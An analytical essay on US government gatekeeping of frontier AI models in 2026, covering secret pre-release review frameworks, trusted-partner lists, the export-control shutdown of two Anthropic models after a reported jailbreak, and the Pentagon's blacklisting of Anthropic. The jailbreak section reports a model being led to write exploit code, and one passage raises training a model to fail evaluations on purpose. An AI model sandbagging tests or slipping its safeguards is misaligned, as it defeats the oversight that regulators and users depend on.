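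These were private decisions, and the two developers competed to some extent for early users. A company that Anthropic turned down could try OpenAI, and a developer that ignored good applicants risked losing them to its competitor. Applicants lose that second chance if the same officials have to approve both lists.

### What the June order provides

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on June 2, twelve days after he cancelled the signing of an earlier version. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a voluntary framework and set up classified tests of a model's ability to carry out cyberattacks. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), after consulting other officials, decides how capable a model must be to count as a "covered frontier model".

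As in the draft that Trump declined to sign in May, a developer can ask the government whether its model is covered. If it is, officials can have the model for up to 30 days before any trusted partner receives it, and the partners receive it before the public. Press reports usually describe this as a review of up to 30 days before public release, but the order doesn't limit how long the partners can have the model before the public does. The 90 days in the May draft covered both the government's and the partners' access, so the cut to 30 days may be smaller than it looks.

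The developer and the government then "collaborate" to select the trusted partners. The order does not specify who decides if they disagree. It gives two purposes for early access. One is to strengthen the cybersecurity of critical infrastructure, which would justify admitting a power company or a maker of hospital software. The other is to "promote secure innovation", which could justify admitting almost any technology company.

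Another part of the order gives a better idea of who might deserve a place. It tells the federal cybersecurity agency to help government bodies and operators of critical infrastructure obtain security tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate, and its examples are rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Many people depend on these organisations, few of which can afford a large security team. But this instruction is to one agency, and officials don't have to apply it when they choose trusted partners.

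Like the May draft, the order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a compulsory licensing system. This doesn't limit officials' powers under other laws, and ten days later the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models off the market. A standard clause at the end says the order gives nobody a right they can enforce in court, so a company that officials leave off the list cannot sue under it, although it might have a claim under another law.

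### Twenty customers for GPT-5.6 Sol

Officials began to influence who got new models before they had finished the framework. On June 26, OpenAI announced that, for now, only customers approved by the Trump administration could use its new model, GPT-5.6 Sol. AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026), an Associated Press report, puts the number of approved customers at roughly 20 and adds that OpenAI had not named any.

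OpenAI agreed to this without much enthusiasm. It judged that Sol was better at finding and fixing flaws than at carrying out attacks, and that the model did not cross the company's risk threshold. It conceded that there could be unforeseen risks, especially if people combined Sol with other tools, and cited that uncertainty to explain the gradual release. But it said that this kind of government process should not "become the long-term default".

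Hours later, Anthropic announced that the administration would let it offer Mythos 5, one of the two models it had withdrawn, to "a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers". That describes the kind of organisation officials were willing to accept, but according to Protect Democracy, neither the government nor Anthropic published the names or the criteria.

The restriction on Sol is among the best-documented parts of this history because OpenAI described it publicly and had no obvious reason to invent a limit on its own sales. It is less clear whether OpenAI was free to refuse. The order made cooperation voluntary, but the Commerce Department had acted against Anthropic only two weeks earlier, and any developer would have taken a request from the same administration seriously.

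Lori Trahan, a Democratic member of Congress who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained that the administration was choosing "company by company", with "No law. No process. No oversight." Congress had indeed passed no law for this purpose. Officials did have a process of some kind, since they approved about 20 customers, but no one outside could examine it.

The approved customers' advantage lasted only 13 days. *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI made GPT-5.6 generally available on July 9. The bank in the example above could have repaired 260 of its 400 flaws in that time. A security company would have had time to test a product, though probably not to win many customers from its competitors.

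### Gold Eagle

On July 14 the White House announced Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse for software flaws that the June order had called for. Protect Democracy notes that the announcement did not identify any participating company, the terms on which companies took part or the programme's legal basis.

Three days later, CNBC reported that the administration had started to dictate who could use the latest frontier models, citing two people familiar with the matter. In the ChinaTechNews version of the report, each detail comes from one unnamed person. One said that Gold Eagle would put the White House in charge of approving companies for access to new models. The report also cites a single person for the claim that future releases through programmes like Glasswing and Daybreak would need explicit government approval of each partner. Some later coverage went further than the evidence allowed. The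 Next Web's *The White House is now deciding who gets access to frontier AI* presents the change as established in its title but adds no sources of its own.

A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases. The official told CNBC that companies could choose whether to take part in testing and meet government experts, and that they alone decided when to release a model and how widely. The denial concerns releases, whereas CNBC's sources were talking about partners. An administration could let a developer choose its release date and still decide which customers may have the model before then. The claim that companies decide the scope of releases is harder to reconcile with OpenAI's June announcement, since a limit of 20 approved customers is clearly a limit on scope.

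There is little support for the claim that Gold Eagle itself would choose the users. The order tasks the clearinghouse with finding, confirming and repairing software flaws and does not mention access to models. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), by September the programme was relying on VINCE, a platform for reporting flaws, instead of the broader system described in July. Companies can use such a platform to warn each other about a flaw, but it is unlikely to be used to decide who gets an unreleased model.

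### The framework that only some companies saw

On August 3, a White House official said that the voluntary framework had been "complete by the deadline" but would not describe its contents. The order had classified only the tests and the threshold, so many people expected to read the rest. But the official told Axios that being unclassified "doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone" (*White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors*, 2026).

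The next day, White House staff went through the framework with invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) cites three people who said there were no plans to publish it. Accounts differ on who was included. Forlini lists Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and "a variety of smaller companies". *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy* (Nolan, 2026) cites a source who said that only a handful of companies were in the room when officials discussed the framework. Gold (2026) found, in *Left-right coalition seeks release of White House AI framework*, that officials had generally excluded smaller and open-source companies. These accounts could all be true if there was more than one meeting, or if a few small companies attended and most did not.

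Most of what outsiders know about the framework comes from unnamed people who were briefed on it. Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026) gives the fullest account. The table compares that account with the order, which is public.

| Question | Published order | Unnamed sources on the framework |
|---|---|---|
| Which models does it cover? | Those above a classified threshold of cyber ability | Closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that pose national security risks |
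| Who reviews them? | The NSA's director decides which models are covered; the order names no single reviewer | Officials from several offices |
| What happens during the review? | The government has access for up to 30 days, with rules on confidentiality and security | Models stay in high-security environments with detailed access logs, and employees have limited access |
| When should a developer submit a model? | Before it goes to other trusted partners | As close to public release as possible |
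| Who are the trusted partners? | Those the developer and the government select together | Unclear, including whether foreign governments qualify |

According to these sources, the framework does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The classified threshold, which officials can share with developers, may clarify these terms. If it doesn't, officials could decide whether a model is covered after learning whose it is.

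Nolan reads the limit on employees' access as a restriction on the developer's own staff, who often use an unreleased model to build the next one. If that is right, a 30-day review would interrupt a company's research as well as its sales. The limit might instead apply to government employees, in which case it would protect the developer from leaks. A company that had read the seven pages would know which reading is correct and could plan its research and release date accordingly, while other companies would have to guess. The Next Web's *The rules for reviewing frontier AI models are secret* makes a similar point about competition, namely that a developer can prepare for a review cheaply only if it knows what the review involves.

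Secrecy also creates doubt about the exemption for open-weight models. Some companies that work with open weights told Nolan they did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to. The exemption should help them by saving the time a review takes. But customers may come to treat a reviewed model as "government-approved", and a company that cannot get a review would then lose business to closed developers. Whether the exemption helps or hurts these companies depends on how much weight a bank or hospital gives to the government's approval, which nobody has measured yet.

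Foreign governments were in much the same position as the uninvited companies. In August, the European Union declined to comment on whether it might become a trusted partner, and Britain did not respond to Axios. Conner (2026) pointed out in *The Many Open Questions* that the question was still open in October. Britain's AI Security Institute tests frontier models, so a rule that kept new models from allied governments until their general release would also deprive the public of some independent testing.

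### Competing for a place

Soon after Trump signed the order, while agencies were still designing the framework, a commentary on Mondaq, a website for legal analysis, suggested that operators of critical infrastructure consider approaching those agencies "to position themselves for trusted-partner designation". This was sensible advice to clients, but lobbying for a privilege usually begins this way too. A large electricity company can easily follow the advice, while a rural hospital probably has nobody in Washington to make the approach.

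The Information's *Confusion Reigns Over White House’s AI Whitelist* described membership of the programme by September as possibly "one of the hottest tickets in corporate America". No one had told companies how officials chose members. Applicants who don't know the criteria can't show that they meet them, so they have to find someone with influence over the decision. Secrecy therefore rewards connections, even if every official involved is honest.

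Keeping the rule unpublished also makes favouritism harder to detect. If a published rule admitted every company that supplies software to more than 100 hospitals, a rejected company that supplies 150 could complain, and a journalist could ask why a company that supplies ten had got in. With an unpublished rule, a rejected company can't tell whether it failed the test or annoyed somebody. Companies hoping for a place also have a reason not to criticise the administration.

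The Protect Democracy complaint lists others who lose. Independent and open-source software developers seem to have no way to become trusted partners. This is unfair, and it is also a security problem, because large companies build their products on free code that a few volunteers may maintain, and a flaw in that code affects all of those companies. Customers cannot find out whether their software suppliers have early access, so they cannot consider this when choosing a supplier. A trusted partner's competitors don't know what it has learned.

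### The coalition's letter and the case for secrecy

Twenty-eight organisations wrote to Trump on September 9, asking him to publish the framework. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), which works for stronger AI rules, led the letter with the Center for Democracy and Technology. The signatories ranged from Public Citizen and the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity and the R Street Institute, which usually oppose regulation. These groups disagree about how strictly the government should regulate AI, so their agreement on publication is unlikely to reflect one industry's interests.

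The letter argues that the public should know how the government uses its position, since it will see the most powerful models first and may gain the power to deny them to the public. It adds that Congress needs to see the framework while writing its own AI legislation, and that secrecy will reduce trust in the government's oversight. It also warns that sharing the framework only with the largest companies "may unduly influence market structure, enable regulatory capture, and entrench" their models.

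The word "may" is appropriate because the letter contains no evidence that any of this has happened. The signatories don't oppose testing before release. They ask for the standards, requirements, structure and operational details, but accept that the government may have to withhold some parts for confidentiality or national security.

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, objects that independent scholars cannot check the results. According to its August commentary, outsiders do not know who the evaluators are or what criteria they use, so they have to take the word of the White House and the companies. This also matters for safety, because outsiders cannot tell a review that misses a dangerous ability from one that correctly finds none.

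The administration gave the public almost no explanation over the summer. The official's remark in August about not broadcasting unclassified material gave no reason for the refusal, and Forlini could not establish whether officials were worried about national security or did not want outside experts to comment. The Next Web raised the concern, which the administration had not raised publicly, that a published framework would show sophisticated attackers what the government checks and what it doesn't. It also pointed out that officials can publish who conducts a review and how long it takes without publishing the tests.

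The case for secrecy is strongest for the tests and the threshold, because a developer or a spy who knew the exact questions could train a model to fail them on purpose. It is weaker for the names of the trusted partners. Attackers could use the names to choose whose accounts to steal, but an approved company might advertise its status anyway, and the government could publish the list once the model was on general sale. The case is weakest for the selection criteria. An attacker would gain very little from learning that officials prefer companies that run power grids, and publishing the criteria would help applicants decide whether to apply.

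### What the lawsuit has produced

Protect Democracy had requested the records on August 7 under the Freedom of Information Act, which requires federal agencies to release documents unless an exemption applies. It asked four agencies for the framework, its legal basis, the names of the participants and the terms of their participation. Three weeks later it had received no records. Only the Office of the National Cyber Director, a White House office that coordinates cybersecurity policy, had responded to the substance of the request, saying it would need more than 20 days because of limited resources, according to Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026). The group sued on September 1.

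One reason for the hurry was that Congress had to decide whether to renew a 2015 law that was due to lapse on September 30. The law gives companies that share information about cyber threats some protection from lawsuits. A senior official had said that without this protection, Gold Eagle would be "fundamentally challenged". Protect Democracy argued that legislators should know how the programme worked before they renewed the law.

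The case seemed at first to go well for the group. On September 15, the AI researcher and critic Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that the government had handed over 132 pages of records, though he thought they revealed the framework only "very partly". The same day, Protect Democracy narrowed its request to four kinds of record, including the framework's text and the documents identifying the trusted partners.

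On October 30, the government refused to release any of the records it had found in response. It did so despite an agreement it had reached with Protect Democracy in September, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. But in such cases an agency generally has to list what it is withholding, and this list is the best evidence so far of how the selection works. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises it:

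| Records | Length | Dates | Main reasons for withholding |
|---|---|---|---|
| The framework, titled "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models" | 7 pages | July 31 | National security; confidential advice inside the government |
| A draft executive order with a discussion of legal authority | 7 pages | May 24 | Confidential and legal advice |
| 28 messages to AI developers identifying trusted partners cleared for early access | 46 pages | June 25 to September 17 | National security; confidential business information |

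The 28 messages confirm the main claim of CNBC's sources. Officials were clearing partners for access to unreleased models and telling the developers which ones. They did so more than twice a week on average over twelve weeks, which suggests a continuing process rather than a single list. The first message is dated the day before OpenAI announced its restriction on Sol, and the framework is dated five weeks after that, so officials were choosing partners for more than a month before they had a final written framework.

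The White House's description of the process as voluntary could still be accurate, since a developer may have asked for the government's opinion on its customers and chosen to follow it. But the word "cleared" suggests that a developer was expected to wait for an answer.

The government justified withholding the messages by saying that it had derived the trusted partners from confidential customer lists submitted to the Office of the National Cyber Director for national security purposes. If this is the usual procedure, the developers supply the candidates and officials decide which of them may have the model. The new system then keeps the conflict of interest in the developers' own lists and adds the officials' discretion. An organisation that isn't already a customer of OpenAI or Anthropic may have no way onto the list, however many people depend on it. The lists also went to the cyber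 director's office rather than the Treasury, which the order put in charge of the clearinghouse. The index contains no record of the terms for joining Gold Eagle.

The reasons for withholding vary in strength. Customer lists are valuable to competitors, and companies might stop sharing them if the government published them. This reason doesn't apply to the framework, which should describe a procedure and not anyone's customers. The national security exemption protects only properly classified information, but in August the official described the framework as unclassified. The government now says in its letter that disclosure could cause "grave damage to national security". Officials may have classified the framework since August, or the remark may have been careless.

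The index doesn't show whether written selection criteria exist. Any criteria may be in the framework, but its seven pages also cover confidentiality, security, insider threats and intellectual property, which leaves little room for detailed rules on partners. Officials may have put the criteria in another document that fell outside the narrowed request, or they may decide case by case.

By early November, neither the framework nor any criteria had been published, and Bot Mutiny found no court ruling on the exemptions. A judge could still read the documents in private and order the government to release some or all of them.

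### Opportunity for favouritism and proof of it

Officials have the opportunity to favour particular companies because they clear the partners without published criteria, and the order gives rejected companies no right of appeal. Protect Democracy's *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) argues that their record should also worry people, because the administration has used regulatory power to set companies against each other and has retaliated against AI companies before. This record is a reason to be suspicious of the list, but it is not evidence of who is on it. The group is more careful in its complaint than on its website, and argues there only that the public cannot tell whether favouritism or undue influence affected the choices.

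None of the court filings or press reports identifies a company that got early access because of a donation or a friendship, or one that lost it because of criticism. Much of the secrecy, including the lack of published criteria, could also be the result of haste rather than favoritism. Officials were reacting quickly to models that had alarmed them and had to keep the number of users small, and the first 20 names may have been obvious choices, such as security companies and operators of large networks. This explanation was more convincing in June than at the end of October, when the government had had five months to write the criteria down.

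Publishing the names of the trusted partners would not by itself show whether officials favoured donors. Large companies are more likely both to run critical systems and to make political donations, so donors could be common on the list even without favouritism. Suppose that 12 of 20 partners had given money to Trump's political causes. If 60 per cent of similar companies that officials turned down had also donated, the list would show no sign of favouring donors. If only 20 per cent had, officials would need to explain the difference. An investigator would therefore need the names of the rejected companies as well as the approved ones.

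## Orders and exceptions aimed at single companies

Officials who approve a developer's customers one by one have some power over that developer. They have much more if they can take its product off the market without removing its competitors' products.

Suppose three developers each expect to earn $100 million from their newest models over the next 18 days. If a general rule stops all three, many customers wait, and each developer might lose $30 million. If an order stops only one, many of its customers switch, and it might lose $80 million while each competitor gains $25 million. That company would give up far more to escape the order than to escape the rule, and it would have to make its case alone. Stigler's politician feared turning away ten industries at once, but when an official singles out one company, its competitors may keep quiet.

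A company under an order written for it alone also knows less about how to get relief. Under a general rule, the company can read what it must do and show a court that it has done it. Under an individual order, compliance may depend on whether the official is satisfied, and the official can ask for things that have little to do with the original problem. This is an ideal setting for rent extraction, the sale of relief from a costly rule. But when a danger comes from one company, an order to that company is the obvious response.

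### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

On June 9, 2026, Anthropic released two versions of the same model. It limited Mythos 5 to a small number of vetted partners for defensive security work and put Fable 5 on general sale with much stronger safeguards against hacking. By the night of June 12, no customer could use either version.

Herrera and Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, trace the shutdown to researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, who had found a jailbreak, a way around a model's safeguards. Amazon told Anthropic about it. On June 11, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the flaw during a White House call on another subject. Officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Bessent, and he did that day. Two sources familiar with Amazon said he also told Bessent he was worried about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, including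 those from other developers.

Accounts of the next day conflict. In Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), an official describes hours of talks early on Friday in which the administration failed to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic describes a call at 1 p.m. that gave the company 90 minutes and no details of the threat. At 5:21 p.m. a letter arrived from Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary. It required a licence before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own foreign employees, could use either model in the United States or abroad. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it shut off both models for everyone, as it explained in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

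*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, identifies two legal grounds in Lutnick's letter. The first is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second is a regulation on goods that foreign military intelligence might use. This regulation lets the department tell a company privately, in an "is informed" letter, that it needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately and require no public consultation. The department had used them before to stop sales of advanced chips to China.

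The Commerce Department had never used one to control access to an AI model, and the law probably doesn't allow it to. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, the department had told companies that letting a foreigner use software over the internet is not an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds that someone who uses Fable receives only its answers, never its weights or source code. Commerce could reply that a user who collects enough answers can train a copy. But the export regulations don't treat giving a finished program to a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can partly reconstruct the source code from it.

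In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, law professor Rozenshtein (2026) found the order's legal basis at least plausible, because an answer that helps someone build a cyberweapon might itself count as controlled technology. No court has settled the question. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer, sued over the order but dropped the case once the models were available again, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026).

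### What Anthropic gave to get its models back

On June 26 Lutnick exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. On June 30 he lifted the controls on both models, and Anthropic put Fable 5 back on sale the next day.

*Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by Spencer Fane, the law firm that had represented Legion, describes the terms. Anthropic promised to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on standards for releasing current and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or if Anthropic broke its commitments. He set no criteria for deciding whether Anthropic had broken them, and provided no hearing or appeal.

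*Redeploying Fable 5* (Anthropic, 2026) gives a longer list. Anthropic said it had trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused more harmless requests. It would also give officials earlier access to important new models, assign staff to help test them, and provide a "significant" amount of computing power for government research. Some of this continued earlier work. Lutnick described the two weeks of talks as an effort to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026).

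The new filter directly addressed the reported flaw, but the free computing power did not. The public may well benefit from the computing power, since government testers need it. But Anthropic offered it while officials were deciding whether the company could sell its best product, so nobody can tell how much it would have offered otherwise.

### Whether the flaw explains the order

Amazon's researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic ran the same tasks on weaker models. Several, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and every model tested could write the same demonstration. Anthropic had an interest in that result, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives also signed a letter calling the threat overstated. Anthropic also reports that the Commerce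 Department's testing centre judged both the company's old and new safeguards extraordinarily strong.

This comparison doesn't fully address the government's worry. Fable 5 and Mythos 5 use the same underlying model, so a technique that defeats Fable's safeguards on an easy task might, with more work, give access to hacking abilities that GPT-5.5 doesn't have. Anthropic replies that Amazon's technique exposed none of those abilities. The government has published no evidence that it did, although Sacks claimed that the technique made a cyberweapon operable.

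Officials were also concerned about who had access to Mythos. Herrera and Nolan cite a Washington Post report that the administration had approved a list of 111 organisations, after which Anthropic added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecommunications company that officials suspected of having ties to China. The National Security Agency was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable came out. So Jassy's call may have started the events of June 12 without being the main reason for them. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the department's export-control bureau, told a House committee that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an assessment of risk. According to S&P Global (2026), he also confirmed that the order had not been reviewed by other departments and said it did not need to be.

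The order was a poor response to either worry. A jailbreak works just as well for an American criminal, whom the licence requirement didn't cover. The order also barred Anthropic's foreign researchers from a model they might have helped to repair. If officials expected Anthropic to shut the models down for everyone, they did address the danger, but they used an export law to achieve a domestic recall. If they were worried about one Korean company, they didn't need to cut off every foreigner. A source close to Anthropic told Herrera and Nolan that Anthropic had already cut off a telecommunications company soon after officials asked.

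The government had helped test Fable's safeguards before the launch, and a person close to Anthropic told the Miami Herald that officials had approved its release. The think tank CEPA criticises the government for disabling the model within 24 hours of a company's complaint, despite having already reviewed it. New evidence can justify reversing an approval, but companies need to know what kind of evidence would be enough.

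### Who gained from the shutdown

A plot by a competitor is an unlikely explanation for the order. OpenAI, Google and other competitors could sell their best models while Anthropic could not, but no report suggests that any of them asked for the order. Amazon had invested $13 billion in Anthropic and planned to invest up to $20 billion more, according to GeekWire, so it had little reason to want the models withdrawn.

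The government obtained commitments from Anthropic, and its order to the company also became a threat to other developers. At the July hearing, Representative Ami Bera asked Kessler whether the government could compel the next developer to come forward. Kessler answered that companies now knew his bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they didn't follow the voluntary process in Trump's June order. The June order itself, however, disclaims compulsory licensing.

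It is less clear whether officials treated similar companies alike. Two weeks after the letter to Anthropic, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 Sol to approved customers at the government's request. But that request delayed a new model and was negotiated in advance, without a formal order, whereas Anthropic had to recall a product already on sale. GPT-5.5 stayed on the market although it could find the same vulnerabilities. Rozenshtein noted reports that officials did not plan to restrict other models with comparable abilities.

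On June 18, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked Lutnick whether the department had evaluated all models, including open-weight ones, against the same standard, and what Anthropic would have to do to get the restriction lifted (Members of Congress, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). Rules published in advance would have answered both questions.

Personal hostility may have played a part. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, celebrated the order as proof that the Pentagon had been right to throw Anthropic out. But the National Security Agency's earlier request suggests that officials were alarmed, and they had two more weeks of experience by the time they dealt with OpenAI. The evidence fits a badly handled response to a real fear at least as well as it fits a plan to punish Anthropic. There is much better evidence of motive in Hegseth's own dispute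 with the company.

### The Pentagon's ban on Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude, Anthropic's general-purpose model, since 2024. Anthropic's terms barred them from using it for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare, in which a machine attacks without a human decision. *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how these limits became a national security dispute after the government had accepted them for two years.

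In autumn 2025 the Pentagon, which the administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" of Claude. Anthropic kept its restrictions on killing without supervision and on surveillance of Americans, but dropped most of the others. It thought Claude was not reliable enough to kill unsupervised, and that surveillance law had not anticipated what AI could do with Americans' data. It also offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

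The Pentagon held that elected leaders, not a software company, decide how the military fights. Under Secretary Emil Michael said Anthropic had suggested that commanders could call the company in real time to ask for an exception to its limits. A general could reasonably object to that arrangement. Michael also argued that a supplier hostile to the department might disable its model or secretly alter it during an operation.

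On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would declare it a supply-chain risk and cut it off from the department and its partners. Or he might use the Defense Production Act, a law for obtaining essential goods, to compel it to supply Claude without the limits. The two threats rested on conflicting judgments, that Claude was too dangerous to use and that it was too important to lose.

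Anthropic publicly refused on February 26. The next day, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth announced that no military contractor could do any business with the company. Under that ban, a caterer with a contract at an army base would have had to stop using Claude for its accounts. The formal designation followed on March 3. On the morning of March 4, Michael wrote "I think we are very close here" in an email to Amodei about their draft contract.

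That email is hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. It makes more sense if officials were using the designation as pressure in a negotiation, or as a public punishment during it.

### Two courts and two laws

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had relied on two laws. In August the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. It found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its public criticism, and had punished the company without first giving it a chance to respond.

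The judge relied heavily on the government's own record. Michael wrote in his memorandum that Anthropic's risk had grown partly because of its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". The government conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. It did not answer Anthropic's evidence that the company could not see, change or switch off a model already running on the Pentagon's systems. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers also tested each new model before using it. The law in question was meant for adversaries who might sabotage military systems, and it did not allow Hegseth to ban contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

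A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that the majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's conclusion that keeping Claude in its systems posed a risk the law covers.

The May hearing, described in Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026), makes the majority's concern clearer. Judge Gregory Katsas, who later wrote the ruling, pointed out that within about three months the military would need a new model, totally different from the current one. Anthropic may be unable to alter a model after delivery, but it trains the next one. Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented, saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach".

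| | California case | Washington case |
|---|---|---|
| Law | A procurement law aimed at sabotage of national security systems | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| What the court reviewed | Trump's order to agencies, Hegseth's ban on contractors and one designation | The exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's supply chain |
| Ruling | August 27: unlawful | September 25: lawful, by two votes to one |
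| Next step | Government expected to appeal | Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13 |

The appeals court's decision left the Pentagon's exclusion of Claude in force under the 2018 law. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), Anthropic argues in its rehearing petition that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility. The petition was apparently still undecided on November 20, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably rehear the case. The full court had reversed pro-executive rulings in three major cases since 2018.

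The stated risk can explain a decision to stop buying Claude. A military that wants no limits on lawful use has good reason to choose a supplier that sets none, and both sides agreed that it was free to do so. But the risk doesn't explain the order to civilian agencies or the ban on contractors' unrelated business, since an accountant's use of Claude, for example, cannot sabotage a weapon.

Other AI companies gained customers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the ban. One Anthropic partner switched to a competitor's model for work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic with concerns. Anthropic feared losing several billion dollars of revenue in 2026, although a preliminary ruling on March 26 limited the immediate damage.

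Hegseth had told Anthropic that the Pentagon's other suppliers had never raised such concerns. That difference was real, but it concerned what the companies asked for and said in public, not how dangerous their models were. Trade associations for government contractors told the California court that their members feared the same treatment. Those companies now have a reason to keep their objections private, and the public may never learn what they were.

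### A share of Nvidia's and AMD's sales to China

Nvidia and AMD bargained with the government for an exception to export controls. In April 2025 the administration began to require licences for the H20 and the MI308, chips that the two companies had designed for China to stay within earlier export limits. Sales stopped, and Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion, mainly for unsold stock. In August, after Trump met Nvidia's head, Jensen Huang, officials began to grant licences. In return, each company was to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from selling these chips in China. Trump told reporters that he had first asked for 20 per cent and that Huang had negotiated him down.

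On $1 billion of sales, the government would get $150 million. If the chips cost $500 million to make and deliver, Nvidia would still keep $350 million that it could not have earned without a licence. The arrangement resembles McChesney's beer tax, except that the money was meant for the treasury, not a campaign fund.

Security concerns can explain either banning these chips or allowing them. Officials defended the sales by arguing that the H20 was far from Nvidia's best product and that selling it would keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. Neither argument explains why Nvidia should pay the treasury 15 per cent. Paying doesn't make a chip that helps the Chinese military less dangerous, and a harmless chip shouldn't need a licence.

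Stigler's oil example suggests a better defence, since charging for a scarce permission lets the public share a gain that would otherwise go to the company. But officials who collect a percentage have a financial reason to approve sales they should refuse.

Critics objected that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the Export Control Reform Act forbids the department to charge a fee for considering a licence application. The administration could call the payment a voluntary agreement, although it had created the need for the agreement by blocking the sales. The two companies best placed to sue were also the ones that wanted the licences. That August, Nvidia told investors that the government had published no regulation requiring the payment, and warned that a demand for a share of revenue could expose it to litigation. Beijing meanwhile discouraged Chinese companies from buying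 the H20, so there was little revenue to share.

In December 2025 Trump offered a similar deal for the H200, a much more powerful Nvidia chip, at 25 per cent. The following month the administration changed its legal form. Under a published rule, the Commerce Department would consider licences for chips of this class case by case, and the chips had to be tested in an American laboratory on their way to China. A 25 per cent tariff applied when they entered the United States from the factories in Taiwan. This avoids an open tax on exports, though critics can fairly object that a tariff on chips imported only to be sent on to China is much the same thing.

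The January 2026 rule treats similar companies more evenly than the August bargain did, because any chip maker can read the conditions and apply. Nvidia and AMD had obtained the same 15 per cent terms, but a smaller chip maker might not have got a meeting with the president. Officials still decide each application, so they keep some bargaining power. The companies gained a market, the treasury a claim on their sales, and Chinese developers access to better chips, which probably hurt competing American developers.

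The administration's fear of foreign access to Fable also looks selective given its treatment of chips. In June, the former White House official Chris McGuire complained in *Emergency Pod* (Schneider, 2026) that Canadians could not use Anthropic's models, while loopholes in the export rules let the chips that run such models reach China.

### Can a government capture a company?

Capture usually means that companies control their regulator. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, a commentary from the British defence think tank RUSI, warns that governments can also capture AI developers. Without a shared standard for who should get access to a model and when, each developer negotiates alone with the government, which can shape what the company sells and to whom. A company that officials have just called a supply-chain risk cannot easily refuse a supposedly voluntary request.

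Rewards can have the same effect as threats. RUSI notes that giving the government early access can help a developer win public contracts, and that being known as a trusted partner may be commercially valuable. While Anthropic was in public conflict with Washington, OpenAI, Google and others mostly kept quiet and pursued their own agreements. Each acted sensibly, but their silence left Anthropic to negotiate alone and showed officials that the tactic worked.

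Carpenter and Moss would not call this capture, but it becomes self-serving official control if officials use their influence for their own ends. The Pentagon case comes closest, since the California court found that punishing criticism was a substantial motive. In the Fable case, Anthropic's concessions mostly served purposes a fair regulator might share, such as better testing, so RUSI argues that the negotiation was unequal, not that abuse was proven.

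RUSI proposes a published standard that all developers would follow. A developer could then refuse an unusual demand by pointing to what its competitors had agreed to, and officials who pressed it further would be opposing the whole industry. RUSI contrasts the secret American threshold with the EU's AI Act, which sets out in law when officials may demand information about a model or evaluate it. RUSI admits that a standard would not remove the pressure. A standard would also take time to write, and if the leading developers wrote it, it could protect them from smaller competitors.

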